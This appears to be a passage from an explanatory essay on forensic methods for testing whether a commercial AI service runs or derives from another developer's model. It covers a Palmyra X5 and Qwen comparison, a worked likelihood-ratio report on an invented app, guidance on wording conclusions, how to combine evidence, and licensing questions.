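### The endpoint that answers like Qwen

Bruckner matched Palmyra X5, an in-house model from the US company Writer, to the open model Qwen3-235B-2507. The average distance between the two models' one-word answers was 0.141. Two halves of the same model's answers typically differ by 0.140, and answers from two different models by 0.463.

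Bruckner's census contains 13,530 pairs of models, so one could expect a few surprising resemblances. However, Parikh asked different questions and found that Palmyra X5 and the same Qwen model were each other's nearest neighbours among the 94 models. If the partner were a matter of luck, Palmyra X5 would land on that Qwen model once in 93 attempts. The resemblance is therefore real, but there are several possible explanations:

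- Writer serves this Qwen model, or a fine-tune of it, under its own name.
- Writer fine-tuned the base from which Alibaba made this Qwen model, which would make the two models siblings.
- Writer trained a different model on Qwen's answers. Neither study measured how close a distilled model can get to its teacher.
- The endpoint doesn't serve the model that Writer sells elsewhere. Both studies used OpenRouter, so the second doesn't rule this out.

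Bruckner also lists updated weights, authorised quantisation and caching as harmless reasons for anomalies. These can explain why an endpoint differs from the model it advertises, but not why it resembles another company's model.

Parikh notes that Writer has not named a base model for X5. Writer has said that the successor, Palmyra x6, is based on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. This shows that Writer builds on open models, which may raise the prior odds that X5 is built on one, but it is not evidence for Qwen in particular. Dates could help more, because the "2507" in the Qwen model's name stands for July 2025, and that version could not explain a resemblance in answers saved before then.

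An examiner could reasonably report that this endpoint's one-word answers resemble Qwen's about as closely as two samples from the same model resemble each other. The evidence would not support a claim that Writer copied Qwen.

### A report on an invented application

Suppose that a company sells Tally, a bookkeeping assistant, and that the developer of Heron, an open-weight chat model, suspects that Tally runs it. All of these are invented. The examiner uses Stemma's approach of counting how many of Heron's unusual mistakes Tally repeats. The main entries in the report might look like this:

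| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | H₁: for at least some of the answers collected, Tally ran Heron or a model derived from Heron's parameters. H₂: Tally ran only models unrelated to Heron. |
| Access | Text answers through an ordinary paid account. The examiner does not know the system prompt, the temperature or whether Tally uses several models. |
| Dates | 20 practice queries on 2 November 2026 and 160 test queries (40 questions in four arrangements) on 3–5 November. The appendix contains every answer with its time. |
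| Decisions made beforehand | On 28 October, the examiner chose 40 unpublished questions and a threshold of 45% matching mistakes, using models that play no part in the validation. |
| Comparison models | 40 chat models from 40 unrelated families, similar to Heron in size and release date. |
| Validation | The examiner ran the comparison models and 60 light fine-tunes of Heron behind a bookkeeping prompt. Of these, 2 comparison models and 54 fine-tunes scored above the threshold. |
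| Result | Tally repeated Heron's mistake in 83 of 160 answers (52%). Seven answers were unreadable and counted as mismatches. |
| Strength of evidence | A score above the threshold is about 18 times as probable under H₁ as under H₂ (95% confidence interval: roughly 5 to 70). |
| Assumptions | Tally's developer fine-tuned Heron on at most 100 million tokens and did not disguise its answers. After fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, 15 of 30 test models scored above the threshold, which gives an LR of about 10 (2 to 40). |
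| Other relationships | 14 of 20 siblings of Heron and 6 of 20 models distilled from it also scored above the threshold. |
| Operator's reply | The examiner sent the findings to Tally's developer on 16 November and attaches the reply. |

The LR is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If one comparison model had scored above the threshold instead of two, the LR would be 36, and with four it would be 9. The published error rates for Stemma imply an LR of 88, but the examiner shouldn't use that figure, because it comes from only seven model families and from different operating conditions.

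In Parikh's experiments, even a one-sentence system prompt that gave the model a name and a friendly manner reduced accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. When a service bills by the token, the examiner can estimate from its bills how much text the operator adds, which would help in writing a realistic prompt for the validation. A one-line question to Palmyra X5 used 243 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o.

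Zhang and colleagues let the examiner try several prompt formats on separate questions before the test. The examiner excludes formats that make the model favour one answer letter, then keeps the one that gives the most readable answers. These practice queries belong in the report because an examiner who instead kept the format that gave the most matches with Heron would inflate the score.

The entry on other relationships could decide the case. The LR for a light fine-tune of Heron is 3 against a distilled model but only about 1.3 (0.90 / 0.70) against a sibling. If Tally's developer replies that it fine-tuned Heron's parent, the LR of 18 doesn't contradict that claim.

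If there were a 20% probability that a developer using Heron had disguised it completely, the LR would fall only slightly, from 18 to about 15.

### Wording the conclusion

The examiner's conclusion should be about the probability of the score, as in the table. It should not be that "Tally is 18 times as likely to run Heron as not" or that "there is a 95% probability that Tally runs Heron", because both claims also depend on prior odds, which are for the court to set.

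"There is only a 5% chance that this is a coincidence" is wrong for the same reason. The 5% is the share of unrelated models that score above the threshold, not the share of models above the threshold that are unrelated.

Everyday words can also mislead. Readers may take "match" to mean identity, although a fifth of the answers could match by luck. The cautious-sounding "consistent with Heron" leaves out how many other models would also be consistent with the score. "Copied" and "stolen" are worse because they imply intent and lack of permission. H₁ can be true even if Tally's developer bought the model from a contractor and never asked where it came from.

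### Adding evidence from files, tokens and documents

A court will usually see other evidence besides the test. The LR for two findings A and B together is

LR(A and B) = [P(A | H₁) / P(A | H₂)] × [P(B | A, H₁) / P(B | A, H₂)]

The second factor measures what B adds for somebody who already knows A. If B follows from A, the factor is 1.

Suppose investigators obtain Tally's configuration file. It lists Heron's architecture, and the parameter count and layer sizes match Heron's. If all derivatives and 5% of unrelated models use this architecture and size, each finding on its own has an LR of 20. The three together also have a combined LR of 20, because any developer who trained a new model with Heron's exact design would produce all three. Multiplying them as if they were independent would wrongly give 8,000. The configuration entry and the parameter counts in the Rakuten case overlap in the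 same way.

Token counts can overlap with behaviour in a less obvious way. Suppose Tally shows its customers how many tokens they have used, and the counts fit Heron's tokenizer. All derivatives in the validation keep this tokenizer, and 4 of the 40 comparison models also use it. This finding alone has an LR of 1 / 0.10 = 10, and multiplying it by 18 would give 180.

However, developers who borrow a tokenizer may also use similar training data, which could make their models repeat Heron's mistakes. The examiner can check this by counting the comparison models that have both features. If one of the two models that scored above the threshold also uses Heron's tokenizer, the joint probability under H₂ is 1/40, and the combined LR is 0.90 / 0.025 = 36. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 250, because the estimate depends on a single model.

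The name an application gives for itself is weak evidence, and it may not be independent of the test result. A distilled model may have learned both the name and the shared mistakes from its teacher's answers.

An internal name like the one in Composer 2's responses is much stronger evidence, since a developer is unlikely to include "kimi-k2p5" in the name of an unrelated model. The examiner then mainly needs to check whether the record of that name is genuine and refers to the model that produced the answers. Multiple news articles about the same record count as one piece of evidence.

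Once a company has named its base model, as Cursor did, the test may add very little. But if a company admits derivation only because a test seemed to prove it, as might happen when a contractor supplied the model, the admission isn't independent of the test.

It would also help if the person who runs the behavioural test did so before seeing the files and documents, much as Grant and Grieve divided their work in the Starbuck case. Someone else can then combine the results. The examiner can estimate how common a tokenizer is, but the court is better placed to judge whether a witness or an invoice is reliable.

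### When derivation is allowed

Open-weight developers generally publish their models so that other people can build on them. 吴 describes several companies that openly build on such models, including the legal AI company Harvey, which trained its model Tenet from Kimi K3. Whether a company is in breach depends on the licence and on what else the company did.

DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone modify and sell the model but requires copies to keep the copyright and licence notices. Rakuten was therefore free to build on DeepSeek's model, but its published copy lacked the required notices. A company that runs such a model on its own servers and sells only the answers doesn't distribute copies, so this condition may never apply to it.

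Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 goes further by requiring anyone who offers a product containing the model or a derivative to prominently display "Built with Llama". A company that uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and then releases it must also begin that model's name with "Llama". The second condition covers distillation, so the difference between a derivative and a distilled model may matter less to Meta than to most licensors. In either case, an examiner can help to show that the product contains Llama, and anyone can check for the notice.

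A separate agreement can change whether a company has broken a model's licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires large products to display the model's name, but Huxiu reports that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through an authorised arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI, and that Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* describes MiniMax-M3 as ready for non-commercial use. A company that sold a product based on it without permission might have broken the licence, whereas HUMAIN had commissioned its version from MiniMax. The same LR would be equally strong evidence of derivation in both cases.

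Derivation can also matter under rules unrelated to the original developer's rights. South Korea runs a state contest to develop a national foundation model, and Huxiu, citing foreign media, reports that at least three of the five finalists had used Chinese open-source models. The evidence concerned parts of the systems. One team's image and audio encoders resembled Qwen's, another's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's, and a third had left a Chinese developer's copyright mark in components it had copied.

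Whether such findings disqualify a team depends on what the contest means by a team's own model. Copied code doesn't make H₁ true, because H₁ concerns parameters. A reused encoder could make H₁ true for that component, even if the team trained the language model from scratch. An examiner would need to find out which components the rules cover before choosing a test, since a test based on a model's exam mistakes would reveal little about an audio encoder.
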